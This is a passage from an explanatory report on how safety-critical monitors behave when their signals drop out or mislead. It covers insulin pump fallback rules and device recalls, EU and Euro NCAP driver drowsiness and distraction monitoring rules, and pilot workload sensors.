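Chakraborty accepts that this method is unsuitable for a cardiac arrest, which leaves no time for a series of questions. Crash detection could use part of it by asking a question after a false alert. When someone at a ski resort cancels an alert, the phone could ask whether they are skiing. If they are, then for the rest of the day it could call for help only after a minute of stillness, returning to its normal settings for the drive home. One answer would prevent several false calls, and a skier who hit a tree and lay motionless would still get help.

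## Insulin pumps that lose their glucose signal

Unlike the watches and phones in the previous section, an automated insulin pump can't wait for more evidence before acting, because it doses its wearer every few minutes. If it loses its glucose readings, it must still set a dose, even if that dose is zero.

Most people who use these pumps have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take in glucose from the blood. Without enough insulin, blood glucose rises and acids called ketones build up. Within hours this can become diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to a seizure, unconsciousness or death.

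### A new dose every five minutes

An automated insulin system combines a sensor that measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm that forecasts it and a pump that adjusts the insulin. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes a system whose pump, the Pod, sticks to the skin for up to three days. The algorithm runs on the Pod, so automatic dosing continues when the wearer's phone is out of range.

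Every five minutes, the algorithm forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery. It starts from an "adaptive rate", an hourly amount based on how much insulin the wearer has recently used. It always pauses delivery if the latest reading is below 60 mg/dL. The wearer still has to request an extra dose for meals. Control-IQ+, the equivalent software from Tandem Diabetes Care (2025), forecasts 30 minutes ahead.

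### Stopping insulin can injure people

Turning the pump off whenever something looks wrong can be dangerous. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a recall involving Tandem's Mobi pumps, some of which raised false occlusion alarms, detecting a blockage when insulin was flowing normally. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

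A false technical alarm on a hospital monitor wastes a nurse's time, but this false alarm cut off the patient's treatment. Stopping the pump is reasonable when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't reaching the wearer anyway. When the alarm is false, stopping the pump interrupts a working insulin supply until somebody responds. A wearer who sleeps through the alarm could go without insulin for hours.

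A pump that has lost only its glucose readings can still deliver insulin, so it can fall back to a fixed rate.

### What Omnipod 5 does without readings

Insulet sets out what happens when the Pod stops receiving glucose readings:

1. For the first 20 minutes, the system stays in its normal Automated Mode, although it has no new readings to respond to.
2. After 20 minutes, it enters a state called "Automated: Limited", and the app shows "Limited".
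3. Every five minutes, it compares the adaptive rate with the rate that the wearer's manual programme sets for that time of day, and delivers the lower of the two.
4. If the algorithm had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, the pause continues until an hour after the last reading. The pump then delivers the lower rate.
5. After an hour without readings, the Pod beeps and the phone sounds and vibrates. The phone repeats its alarm every 15 minutes until the wearer acknowledges it, and a new alarm follows an hour later if readings are still missing.
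6. When readings return, automatic adjustment resumes without any action by the wearer.

The 20-minute wait allows for brief interruptions, which can happen when the wearer's body blocks the radio signal between the sensor and the Pod. The wait is short enough that an outdated forecast doesn't control the dose for long.

If the pump falls back to the lower of the adaptive rate and the manually programmed rate, the fallback is too high only if both rates are. The adaptive rate could be too high after a week of illness, because people often need more insulin while they are ill. The manual rate could be too high because the wearer set it months ago and has rarely used it since. However, glucose will tend to drift upwards during a long gap in the signal if the pump uses the lower rate.

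The pump limits pauses to one hour because glucose readings become less useful as they age. A reading that showed glucose falling is a good reason to withhold insulin for a few minutes, but a poor reason to still be withholding it an hour later. The sepsis predictor COMPOSER discounts old readings gradually, whereas the pump makes one abrupt change at one hour.

The alarm also avoids the fault that left John Follon unmonitored in hospital. Acknowledging the alarm silences it for a while, but it sounds again if the readings have not resumed.

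With a Dexcom sensor, a phone may still be receiving glucose readings after the Pod has stopped receiving them. The wearer can then check the phone and decide whether to switch to the manual programme.

Patient leaflets may simplify these rules. RUH, an NHS hospital in Bath, tells families in a leaflet that if the sensor stops working, the pump will switch to manual mode and deliver the preset rate (RUH, 2025). The leaflet correctly says that they don't need to go back to insulin pens, but a parent who relied on it could expect the full manual rate when the pump was delivering less, or nothing for up to an hour.

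### Two hours without a signal overnight

Suppose a wearer's adaptive rate is 0.6 units an hour and their manual programme is set to 0.9 overnight. The readings stop at 02:00 and return at 04:00. The table shows how much insulin the pump delivers, assuming it also uses the adaptive rate for the first 20 minutes unless it had paused:

| Time | If insulin was flowing at 02:00 | If the pump had paused | What the pump tells the wearer |
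|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–02:20 | 0.2 units | None | No alarm yet |
| 02:20–03:00 | 0.4 units | None | "Limited" on the screen |
| 03:00–04:00 | 0.6 units | 0.6 units | Alarm from 03:00 |
| Total | 1.2 units | 0.6 units | |

A sleeping wearer won't see "Limited" on the screen, so the first useful warning comes at 03:00. The delay is acceptable because the pump has a reasonable fallback. An alarm at 02:20 would wake people for many gaps that were about to end.

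The next table compares Omnipod's fallback with three simpler rules. It assumes that glucose was 220 mg/dL at 02:00, that the algorithm was delivering 2.4 units an hour to bring it down, and that each unit beyond what the body needs eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL.

| Rule during the gap | Insulin in two hours | Eventual glucose if the body needs 0.9 units an hour | If it needs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
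| Stop | 0 | 310 | 280 |
| Lower of the two rates | 1.2 units | 250 | 220 |
| Manual programme | 1.8 units | 220 | 190 |
| Keep the last rate | 4.8 units | 70 | 40 |

Keeping the last rate is the most dangerous rule, because 2.4 units an hour was a temporary correction and without glucose readings the pump cannot determine when to end it. Stopping insulin does less harm over two hours, but the harm grows as the gap lengthens. After eight hours, a person who needs 0.9 units an hour would have missed 7.2 units and could be developing ketoacidosis.

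The manual programme looks better than the lower rate here because glucose started high. If it had started at 80 mg/dL and the body needed only 0.6 units an hour, the manual programme would have brought it down to 50, while the lower rate would have kept it at 80. If the body needed 0.9, the lower rate would have let glucose rise to 110, which is harmless. The pump has no readings to show which rate the body needs, so it makes sense to accept slightly high glucose to avoid a dangerous low.

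These figures are simplified. Insulin acts over several hours, so some from earlier doses would still be working at 02:00. A real pump would need testing on signal gaps that begin soon after a meal or a large dose.

### Returning to automatic dosing

When a pump resumes automatically after a gap, the first reading doesn't show whether glucose is rising or falling. If glucose was 260 mg/dL at 02:00 and is 180 at 04:00, it has fallen by an average of 40 mg/dL an hour. It might still be falling, or it might have reached 150 at 03:15 and be rising again, and the right dose differs in the two cases.

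An error of this kind led to a recall in early 2025. According to the FDA, version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software estimated glucose trends incorrectly across a gap in sensor data when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end. The pump could deliver too much or too little insulin as a result. The recall covered only 63 t:slim X2 pumps (RegDataLab, *Z-1519-2025*, 2025) and 85 Mobi pumps (RegDataLab, *Z-1520-2025*, 2025), but the agency put it in Class I, its most serious category.

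A cautious design would stay at the fallback rate until it had two or three new readings, which takes 10 or 15 minutes, and would calculate the trend only from those. It could still pause insulin immediately if the first new reading was low.

Omnipod 5 does require the wearer to act if it has paused insulin for too long and glucose hasn't responded as expected. The app sounds a "Check blood glucose" alarm. Newer Pods then stay in Limited until the wearer taps "OK", which they are supposed to do only after testing their blood glucose. With older Pod software, the wearer must switch to manual mode for at least five minutes.

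Treating missing and suspect readings differently is sensible. A gap is resolved when readings return, but more readings from a suspect sensor prove little, so the pump needs outside confirmation. The newer design is less disruptive, but a tired wearer can easily tap "OK" without doing the test.

### Time in Limited counts as automated

Omnipod 5 logs how long it spends in each state. A brochure from LMC (2025), a Canadian group of diabetes clinics, reproduces a sample report covering about six and a half days. The pump was in Automated Mode 99% of the time, including one hour in the Limited state, and in manual mode for two hours.

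The 99% figure overstates coverage because it includes the hour when the pump wasn't responding to glucose. One hour makes little difference, but a wearer with a badly placed sensor could spend many hours in Limited and still appear to have near-constant automation. Doctors should look at the Limited figure separately.

Good real-world evidence on how these gaps affect glucose control is hard to find, and a sample report can't provide it. Time in Limited is also hard to study because the readings that would show its effect are usually missing. Researchers could start with gaps in which a Dexcom phone app kept receiving readings after the Pod had lost them. Comparing glucose during and after those gaps with glucose at the same hours on other nights would show whether the fallback rate is usually too low.

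### Sensors that read too low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were reporting falsely low glucose levels. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1021-2026* (2026), a copy of the agency's record, attributes the error to a manufacturing problem that could let carbon build up in the sensor.

Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors distributed in the United States. About half of them had already expired or been used. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide and seven deaths that might be connected. Of these, 57 events and none of the deaths were in the United States. By 7 January 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, serious injuries had risen to 860, while deaths remained at seven. The agency made this a Class I recall too.

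The American figures suggest at least one severe event for every 26,000 sensors used. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the 1.5 million sensors expired unused and people don't report every injury. But a report doesn't prove that the sensor caused the harm.

A falsely low glucose reading can harm people by leading them to eat sugar they don't need, or to skip or delay insulin. An automated pump can skip the insulin without their input. Insulet, whose Omnipod 5 pump works with the Libre 3 Plus sensor, warns that falsely low readings can cause a prolonged pause in insulin, leading to ketoacidosis or death.

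Falsely high readings carry the opposite danger, because a person or a pump could respond by delivering insulin that isn't needed. In July 2024, Abbott (2024) issued a correction for a small number of Libre 3 sensors, from three lots, that could read too high.

Abbott told users to check their sensor's serial number on a website, throw away any affected sensor and request a free replacement. It also told them to use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* says the company learned of the false lows through reports from users, so some users had evidently noticed that the numbers were wrong.

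### Why the missing-signal rule can't help

A faulty Libre sensor keeps sending readings on time. The rule for missing readings checks only whether they arrive, so it never takes effect.

When the wearer's glucose is high, a sensor that stops working is safer than one that reads too low. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and the sensor reports 55. Omnipod 5 pauses insulin because the reading is below 60, and each new false reading extends the pause. The pause can continue until the pump raises its "Check blood glucose" alarm, whereas insulin would have restarted within an hour if the sensor had stopped working.

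That alarm is the pump's best built-in protection. After a long pause in insulin, glucose should rise. If the readings stay low, either the sensor is wrong or the wearer has a real low that isn't responding to the pause, perhaps because of a large earlier dose. The pump's data can't distinguish the two, but either is a good reason for a blood test.

A second possible protection is to check how fast the readings change. A fall from 180 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes is too fast to be believable, so the pump should flag it. If the sensor then stays near 60, every later change looks normal, so the pump should prompt the user for a blood test after any suspicious jump, even if the next readings are steady. The check might never catch a sensor that drifts down slowly or reads too low from the start.

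A fingerstick, in which the wearer tests a drop of blood with a meter, is much stronger evidence than the sensor's own readings because the meter doesn't share the sensor's fault. Suppose one sensor in 200 reads falsely low, and that a faulty sensor shows an unexplained two-hour low on 80% of nights, compared with 1% for a good one. Over 20,000 nights, faulty sensors would produce 80 of these lows and good ones 199, so 29% of the lows would be false. That is too many to ignore, but most of the lows would still be real, so the pump shouldn't override the sensor and deliver insulin on this evidence alone.

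A fingerstick test only happens if somebody decides to do it. Abbott's advice depends on wearers noticing a mismatch, which they can't do while asleep, and a small child may be unable to explain one. Routine tests soon after fitting each new sensor and before bed would catch some faults without waiting for symptoms.

A second glucose sensor would help too, unless it came from the same production line and had the same fault. Measuring something other than glucose may be better. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised Abbott's Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor to monitor both glucose and ketones continuously. If the glucose reading stayed low while ketones rose steadily, the wearer might be short of insulin, and the pump could prompt them to do a blood test.

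Ketones also rise when people fast, so the pump shouldn't automatically add insulin in response to a high ketone reading. Ketone readings wouldn't give early warning of falsely high glucose readings either, where the danger is too much insulin.

### Correct readings with no audible alert

Even an accurate reading doesn't protect a wearer who never hears the alert. In 2025, Dexcom recalled some of its glucose receivers, the handheld devices that show readings and sound alarms. According to the FDA, defective foam or an assembly error could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. Its *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* warned that users could miss alerts for dangerous glucose levels.

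ACP's *Glucose monitoring receivers recalled* (2025) lists at least 56 reported injuries and no deaths. The speaker fault didn't affect people who used Dexcom's phone apps. MedTech Dive reported that the receivers could still vibrate and show warnings on the screen, but vibration is little use if the receiver is on a bedside table and its owner is asleep. Dexcom had received 112 complaints by early June, which may be an undercount because a broken speaker is easy to overlook until an alarm fails to sound.

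The FDA advised all users of glucose receivers to test the speaker every time they charge the device, whether or not it was part of the recall. This is a good habit because a receiver that has been silent all week may be broken or may have had no reason to sound an alert.

Phone apps can also lose a glucose sensor's signal. Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026) describes an app with a security vulnerability and a fault that could cause Abbott's Lingo sensor to disconnect from it and not reconnect. The same page lists a January 2024 recall of the Libre 3 app on phones running Android 13. That app could lose the signal for long periods and so fail to deliver readings or alarms.

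Omnipod 5 reduces this risk by sounding its missing-readings alarm from both the Pod and the phone, so the Pod can still beep if the phone is broken, flat or in another room.

### Withholding only part of a forecast

Omnipod 5 either adjusts insulin to its glucose forecast or, after 20 minutes without readings, stops using one. There are options in between. In February 2026, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, described three ways for software that predicts a series of future values to abstain:

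- Full abstention withholds the whole forecast. The paper's example is a recording made very noisy by a poorly attached sensor.
- Partial abstention gives the forecast up to some point and withholds the rest.
- Interval abstention gives one continuous stretch, which can start later, and withholds everything outside it.

In all three, the designer fixes a minimum coverage, such as 80% of all the time steps, and the software minimises its average error within that limit. The method estimates the error at each step from the recent data. Under partial abstention, it then chooses the length e that gives the lowest value of:

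(sum of the expected errors for the first e steps) − γe

Here γ is a reward for each extra step, set high enough to reach the required coverage. Suppose a one-hour glucose forecast has six ten-minute steps, with expected errors of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and γ is 6. Adding up the errors and subtracting 6 for each step gives totals of −5, −9, −12, −13, −11 and −5 for one to six steps. The lowest total is at four steps, so the software gives a 40-minute forecast and withholds the last 20.

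A pump could reduce automation gradually as the reliable part of its glucose forecast gets shorter. With a reliable one-hour forecast, it could adjust insulin as usual. If only the first 20 minutes were reliable, it could still pause insulin if it predicted low glucose, but not deliver more than the baseline rate, because much of a dose's effect comes after 20 minutes. With no reliable forecast, it would use the fixed rate.

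The method would need changes before a pump could use it. Stradiotti and colleagues measure squared error, which treats a forecast 40 mg/dL too high the same as one 40 mg/dL too low. For a pump, the high forecast is usually more dangerous because it leads to extra insulin. The minimum coverage is also a poor fit for safety because it applies on average across all forecasts, so if many sensors were faulty at once, the threshold could still let through unreliable forecasts. A pump should be able to withhold every forecast, since it has a fixed rate to use instead.

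The method also wouldn't solve the Libre problem. It estimates its uncertainty from the same readings it uses for the forecast, and a smooth series of false lows can look just like a series of real ones. The software could predict with low uncertainty that glucose would stay at 55 mg/dL, and the pump would continue to withhold insulin.

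## Driver drowsiness and distraction monitors

An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings can fall back to a fixed rate, but a car that can't detect whether its driver is awake has no equivalent, because in ordinary driving the person being monitored is also steering. The car can warn the driver, prepare to brake earlier or do nothing. Doing nothing is dangerous because a sleeping driver can kill people within seconds, but a driver who hears false warnings every day will try to turn them off.

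### Steering patterns and faces

One kind of monitor infers drowsiness from how the car moves. Alert drivers make many small steering corrections. As they get sleepy, they make fewer of these and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The software measures the steering directly and usually tracks lane position with a forward-facing camera, so it doesn't need a view of the driver.

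Camera-based monitors film the driver's face and measure how far the eyelids are open, where the eyes are looking and which way the head is turned. Test engineers call a glance made by turning the head an "owl" movement, and one made with the eyes alone a "lizard" movement. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the camera can still follow owl movements, but it misses lizard movements and closed eyes.

Different conditions defeat the two kinds:

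| Condition | Steering and lane monitor | Face camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dark sunglasses | No effect | Can lose the eyes |
| Face mask | No effect | Loses the nose and mouth |
| Low sun | Glare can hide the lane markings | Glare can hide the face |
| Unusual posture, or a hand on top of the wheel | Little effect | Can lose the whole face |
| No lane markings | Loses lane position but still has steering | No effect |
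| Low speed or town driving | Steering varies too much to interpret | Little effect |

A car with both kinds of monitor could often rely on one when the other fails. The main exception is low sun, which can affect both at once.

### What the EU requires for drowsiness

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* has applied since 6 July 2022 and covers cars, vans, lorries and buses designed to exceed 70 km/h. The monitor must switch on above 70 km/h and then keep working between 65 and 130 km/h. It can take up to five minutes to start monitoring. If the software needs to learn the driver's habits, the test can leave out results from the first 30 minutes.

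The law requires the monitor to work by day and by night, but only on multi-lane roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane, and in weather that doesn't limit its operation. It doesn't have to warn drivers on an unmarked country road, or at 60 km/h on any road.

The regulation defines drowsiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn the driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. The warning must come as soon as possible after the driving behaviour that indicates drowsiness, but the regulation sets no limit in seconds.

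The manufacturer runs the main test on at least ten people, who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The monitor passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% on an open road, or if a statistical lower limit on sensitivity is above 20%. A monitor that misses nearly six in ten drowsy drivers can therefore go on sale. The scoring is also lenient, since it doesn't count a miss if someone's ratings go from 7 to 8 and back to 7 without a warning. The European Commission justifies the low thresholds by pointing to immature technology and the difficulty of judging a person's state from their steering.

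Manufacturers must design the monitor to "avoid or minimise" errors, but there is no pass mark for false warnings. A monitor that beeped every five minutes would score 100% for sensitivity. The test also excludes participants who never become drowsy enough to produce a correct warning or a miss, so false warnings to people who stay alert don't appear in the results. An approval authority would presumably reject a car that beeped constantly, but a car that gave enough false warnings to annoy drivers could still pass.

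### What the EU requires for distraction

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers distraction. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2023) and Europalov, a Norwegian website on European law, both give the dates as 7 July 2024 for new types of vehicle and 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles.

The European Commission's annexes to the regulation (2023) require the monitor to switch on above 20 km/h and allow it up to a minute to calibrate itself. The monitor must warn a driver who looks down, generally at something more than 30° below eye level, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers can add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds and 181 metres in 5 seconds.

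By default, the rule excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10° border around them, so a driver can read a phone held up against the windscreen without getting a warning. Repeated short glances don't trigger a warning either. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated glances, mental distraction and body movements such as turning to look behind.

In the approval test, a driver looks at up to 14 places, including their lap, the gear lever and the central screen, at two speeds. If the monitor misses a glance, the testers try that place up to twice more, and the car fails only if the monitor misses both repeat glances. A monitor that misses one long glance in five at random would have a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row, so it would pass all 28 measurements about 80% of the time. The test is better at finding consistent faults, such as a steering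 wheel that hides the driver's eyes whenever they look at their lap.

The driver in the official test can be someone with no glasses, hat, mask or beard, so the test can avoid most of the things that hide a face. Manufacturers must separately submit evidence that the monitor works for a representative part of the driving population. As with drowsiness monitors, they must also design it to minimise false warnings, but there is no numerical limit on how many are acceptable.

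These limits may spread beyond Europe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes a proposed United Nations regulation based on the EU's distraction rules and reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in March 2026.

### What the driver learns when the monitor fails

Both EU regulations require a constant warning light for a lasting fault, such as a broken or covered sensor. Their rules for a temporary loss of signal are much weaker. The drowsiness regulation exempts brief obstructions such as sun glare. The distraction regulation requires the manufacturer to tell drivers about the system's limitation when the camera can't detect enough of the face, but allows this "via written information", so a page in the handbook would apparently be enough.

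A driver in dark sunglasses could therefore drive all day without a working distraction monitor, and nothing on the dashboard would show it. The driver would probably take the silence to mean the monitor was working and had found nothing wrong. Nurses using the sepsis predictor COMPOSER had the same problem.

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, is stricter. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers compete for them. Driver monitoring rose from 2 points to 25 in 2026, according to Auto Express. To earn any of these points under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a monitor must handle the following:

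| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Keep working |
| Clear glasses, beards, face masks | Keep working |
| Dark sunglasses, hats and caps, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up, one hand on top of the wheel | Keep working, or tell the driver within ten seconds |

If the monitor stops working, the car must show a message continuously or about every ten minutes. Any audible message can play only once per journey. This is a good way to report abstention, since the driver can find out that the monitor is off without hearing about it repeatedly.

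The protocol's definitions leave a gap in the duty to inform. The duty applies when a monitor is "non-functional" or inactive, and the protocol defines non-functional as the loss of the entire system. A camera that can track the head but not the eyes is only "degraded". Read literally, the protocol doesn't require the car to report this fault, even though the camera can no longer detect whether the driver's eyes are closed.

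Tests of driver monitors also largely avoid low sun. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has the test driver wear a randomly chosen cap, hat, pair of sunglasses or mask, which is much more realistic than the EU test. But it tells laboratories not to drive towards or away from direct sun, and the EU distraction test also minimises the effect of sunlight. These restrictions make the results repeatable, but a commuter who drives into the sunrise may be relying on a monitor that nobody has tested in those conditions. Euro NCAP also drives each car on public roads, where it may encounter low sun by chance.

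### When the driver does not respond

Euro NCAP's protocol sets out how a car should classify a driver whose eyes have closed, and how it should respond:

| Time since the eyes closed | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | Microsleep | Urgent warning, with earlier collision and lane support |
| 3 seconds | Sleep | The same |
| 6 seconds | Unresponsive | A distinct warning |
| About 11 seconds | Still unresponsive | The car slows to a stop, or to below 10 km/h, while staying in its lane and keeping its distance |

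The last row assumes that the distinct warning starts at six seconds, because the car must act within five seconds of that warning. A car can also classify a driver as unresponsive if their eyes don't return to the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

This resembles the countdown on a watch that detects a fall, but it has to be much shorter because a car travels about 400 metres in 11 seconds at 130 km/h. Stopping a car unnecessarily on a motorway is also riskier than making an unnecessary phone call, since the cars behind may hit it.

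The emergency stop is worth only 2 of the 25 points, so a manufacturer can leave it out and still score well.

### How many false warnings to expect

Independent road tests from 2025 and 2026 that count false and missed warnings are hard to find, and so are figures on how many drivers switch these monitors off. The most useful public numbers are targets. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests a detection rate and a false-alert rate for each state, and stresses that these are not pass marks. The last column below shows what the false-alert rates would mean for someone who drives 300 hours a year:

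| State | Share detected | False alerts per hour | False alerts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 60–80% | 0.05 | 15 |
| Repeated short distraction | 60% | 0.05 | 15 |
| Phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 15 |
| Drowsiness and other impairment | 40% for drowsiness | 0.5 | 150 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 3 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 0.3 |

How useful a drowsiness monitor seems may depend on how often the driver becomes drowsy. Suppose someone becomes dangerously drowsy once in every 50 hours of driving. A monitor that only just met the guidance would give them 25 false alerts in that time and an average of 0.4 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. For a night-shift lorry driver who becomes dangerously drowsy every five hours, about 14% would be true.

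The targets for the rarest alerts are hard to verify, which matters because falsely classifying a driver as unresponsive can stop the car. The guidance suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving. Even 200 hours without a false alert would show only that the true rate was probably below 0.015 an hour, which is three times the target for sleep and 15 times the target for an unresponsive driver. It would take about 3,000 hours without a false alert to support the unresponsive-driver target of 0.001 an hour.

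The laboratories' own checks add little on drowsiness, because test drivers can close their eyes on request but can't make themselves sleepy. Euro NCAP therefore relies mainly on the manufacturer's dossier, although it can investigate further. On public roads, its test drivers note any irrelevant warnings, such as a drowsiness alert when they feel wide awake. Euro NCAP can then withhold the points for a feature that drivers are unlikely to accept. Unlike the EU's pass marks, this gives manufacturers a reason to limit false warnings.

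### Warning on weak evidence or staying silent

The Commission's documents attribute 10–25% of crashes in the EU to fatigue and 10–30% of crashes in Europe to distraction, though such causes are hard to establish afterwards. The case for warning early is that a missed warning can kill several people, while a false one briefly irritates the driver. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false warning, then under the earlier cost rule the monitor should warn whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. By that standard, even a drowsiness alert that is right less than 2% of the time is worth giving.

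The case for staying silent is that false warnings can affect how drivers respond to later ones, which is missed when each warning is weighed separately. Drivers who hear many false warnings may start to ignore them, as nurses do with alarms. Unlike most nurses, they can also switch the warnings off and lose all benefit from the monitor. Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 80% of dangerous episodes, while a quieter one detects 50% and is switched off by 10% of drivers. The quieter one warns drivers in 45% of episodes. The sensitive one does better only if fewer than about 44% of drivers switch it off.

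The two sides would mainly need to know that switch-off rate, though an average could still mislead them. If the people who disable the monitor are mostly those whose glasses or eyelids cause camera errors, a better camera would solve the problem. If they are mostly tired long-distance drivers who get frequent correct warnings, the people who need the monitor most would be going without it. Cars could record when drivers switch the warnings off and which warning came just before. However, both EU regulations allow the monitor to continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, in a closed loop, which protects privacy but makes such a study harder to run.

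Regulators have partly accepted both arguments. Under EU rules, a driver can turn off drowsiness warnings but not the monitor behind them, and can turn off either distraction warnings or the whole distraction monitor. Both normally come back on the next time the car starts. Euro NCAP gives no points if a single quick push of a button can turn the monitor off. These rules prevent people from disabling the monitor once and forgetting, but someone who gets false warnings every day will just learn the sequence of buttons. The European Transport Safety Council campaigns for stricter rules, but its *Euro NCAP* argues that speed-limit assistance, a related feature, has to work in the real world if drivers are to accept it.

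The better policy depends on the driver's state. Eyes closed for three seconds are strong evidence, and there is no time to collect more, so the car should sound an alarm immediately. Drowsiness inferred from steering builds up over many minutes, which leaves time for a milder first step, such as suggesting a break. A mistaken suggestion is much easier to tolerate than a false alarm. The EU regulation lets manufacturers show information before the warning itself, and Euro NCAP accepts a suggested rest stop on the navigation screen as an alternative warning.

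A car can also act on weak evidence silently. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, if a driver looks away for a second, the car should set its collision warning or automatic braking to trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual. At 80 km/h, that is about 4.4 metres. An attentive driver would rarely notice, because the change matters only if a crash is already likely. The protocol also lets a car with this kind of response stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, so a driver who finds the warnings annoying can stop them without losing all of the protection.

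Good monitoring can also reduce unnecessary warnings from other systems. When the camera shows that the driver is watching the road, the car can suppress lane-departure warnings that it would give to a driver looking at a phone.

### When the camera loses the driver's face

If the camera can't find the driver's face, the car has to treat the driver as attentive, inattentive or unknown. Suppose drivers are dangerously inattentive 1% of the time, and the camera loses the face in 30% of those moments because people bend down to reach for something or slump in their seat. Suppose it also loses the face 2% of the rest of the time because of sunglasses, glare or a raised hand. Losing the face then raises the chance that the driver is dangerously inattentive from 1% to about 13%, but a harmless cause is still much more likely.

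At 13%, an audible distraction warning in ordinary driving would usually be wrong, and someone who always wears sunglasses would hear it constantly. Earlier braking is a better response because it does little harm when the driver is attentive. Euro NCAP's protocol lets manufacturers demonstrate the benefit of earlier braking with the driver in a "distracted or unknown" state, so a car can treat the two alike.

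The case for treating an unseen driver as inattentive is much stronger when the car is steering and controlling its own speed. In these assisted modes, the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. But the driver's steering no longer provides much information, so the camera is the main way to check. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets these conditions for scoring points on distraction monitoring:

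- The driver can't switch on assisted driving while the camera is completely blocked or broken.
- If the camera stops working during assisted driving, the assistance must end within ten seconds.
- The driver can't switch it on again until the camera is working.

A car that offers assisted driving loses all 25 driver-monitoring points in its star rating if it ignores these conditions. Such a car must score at least half of the 25 points in this protocol to earn any of them in the rating. Distraction monitoring accounts for 20 of the 25, so a car that ignores the conditions can score at most 5.

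Ending the assistance when the camera is blocked doesn't imply that the driver was inattentive. An attentive driver loses a convenience and steers the car themselves, as they would in any older car, while an inattentive driver loses the feature that made it easy to stop watching the road. The rule also removes an incentive to cover the camera, since tape over the lens would otherwise give the driver assistance without supervision.

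The policy can still be unfair to people the camera often fails to recognise. Euro NCAP offers bonus points for cars that lock the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. A camera that misreads someone's eyes once will probably do it again, so the same few drivers could be locked out repeatedly, even though three false alerts in half an hour would be very rare if they were independent.

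Ending driving assistance when the camera loses sight of the driver is most dangerous if the driver has lost consciousness. The software may be unable to distinguish a driver who has slumped out of view from a blocked camera, and ending the assistance would then leave nobody steering. The car should first tell the driver to take the wheel, and hand over control only if they do. Euro NCAP already awards points to cars that identify an unresponsive driver from prolonged steering inactivity, which doesn't require a camera, and then bring themselves to a controlled stop. Cars earn extra points for moving to the emergency lane. If the camera cannot find the driver's face and nobody has touched the wheel after an urgent warning, the car should keep steering until it has stopped.

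## Mental workload and stress monitors for pilots and other operators

Engineers can test a drowsiness camera against a visible sign, such as a driver's closed eyes. Mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, has no such sign. An air traffic controller handling twelve aircraft may look much the same whether they are comfortable or about to lose track of one.

Researchers want to estimate workload from bodily signals so that a computer can take over some tasks when the operator has too many. If the sensor drops out while the operator depends on the computer, withdrawing that help gives more work to someone who already has too much.

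### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a task gets harder, theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) usually strengthen over the front of the head, and alpha waves (about 8 to 13) weaken further back. Other monitors use the heart, the skin or the eyes, and all four signals also change for reasons unrelated to workload:

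| Signal | Usual change under high workload | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Stronger theta waves, weaker alpha waves | Blinks, speech, muscle movement |
| Heart | Faster and more even beats | Physical effort, acceleration |
| Skin | More sweat, so the skin conducts electricity better | Heat, physical effort |
| Eyes | Wider pupils, different blinks and fixations | Changes in light, glasses |

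Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, used a wrist sensor to record four student pilots on real training flights. Skin conductance rose during the flight in three of them, but cabin warmth may have contributed. Two of the three had large peaks just after the flight, while pushing the aircraft back to its parking spot. A stress monitor could easily have raised a false alert then. The pilots' own stress ratings hardly changed between the start and end of the flight.

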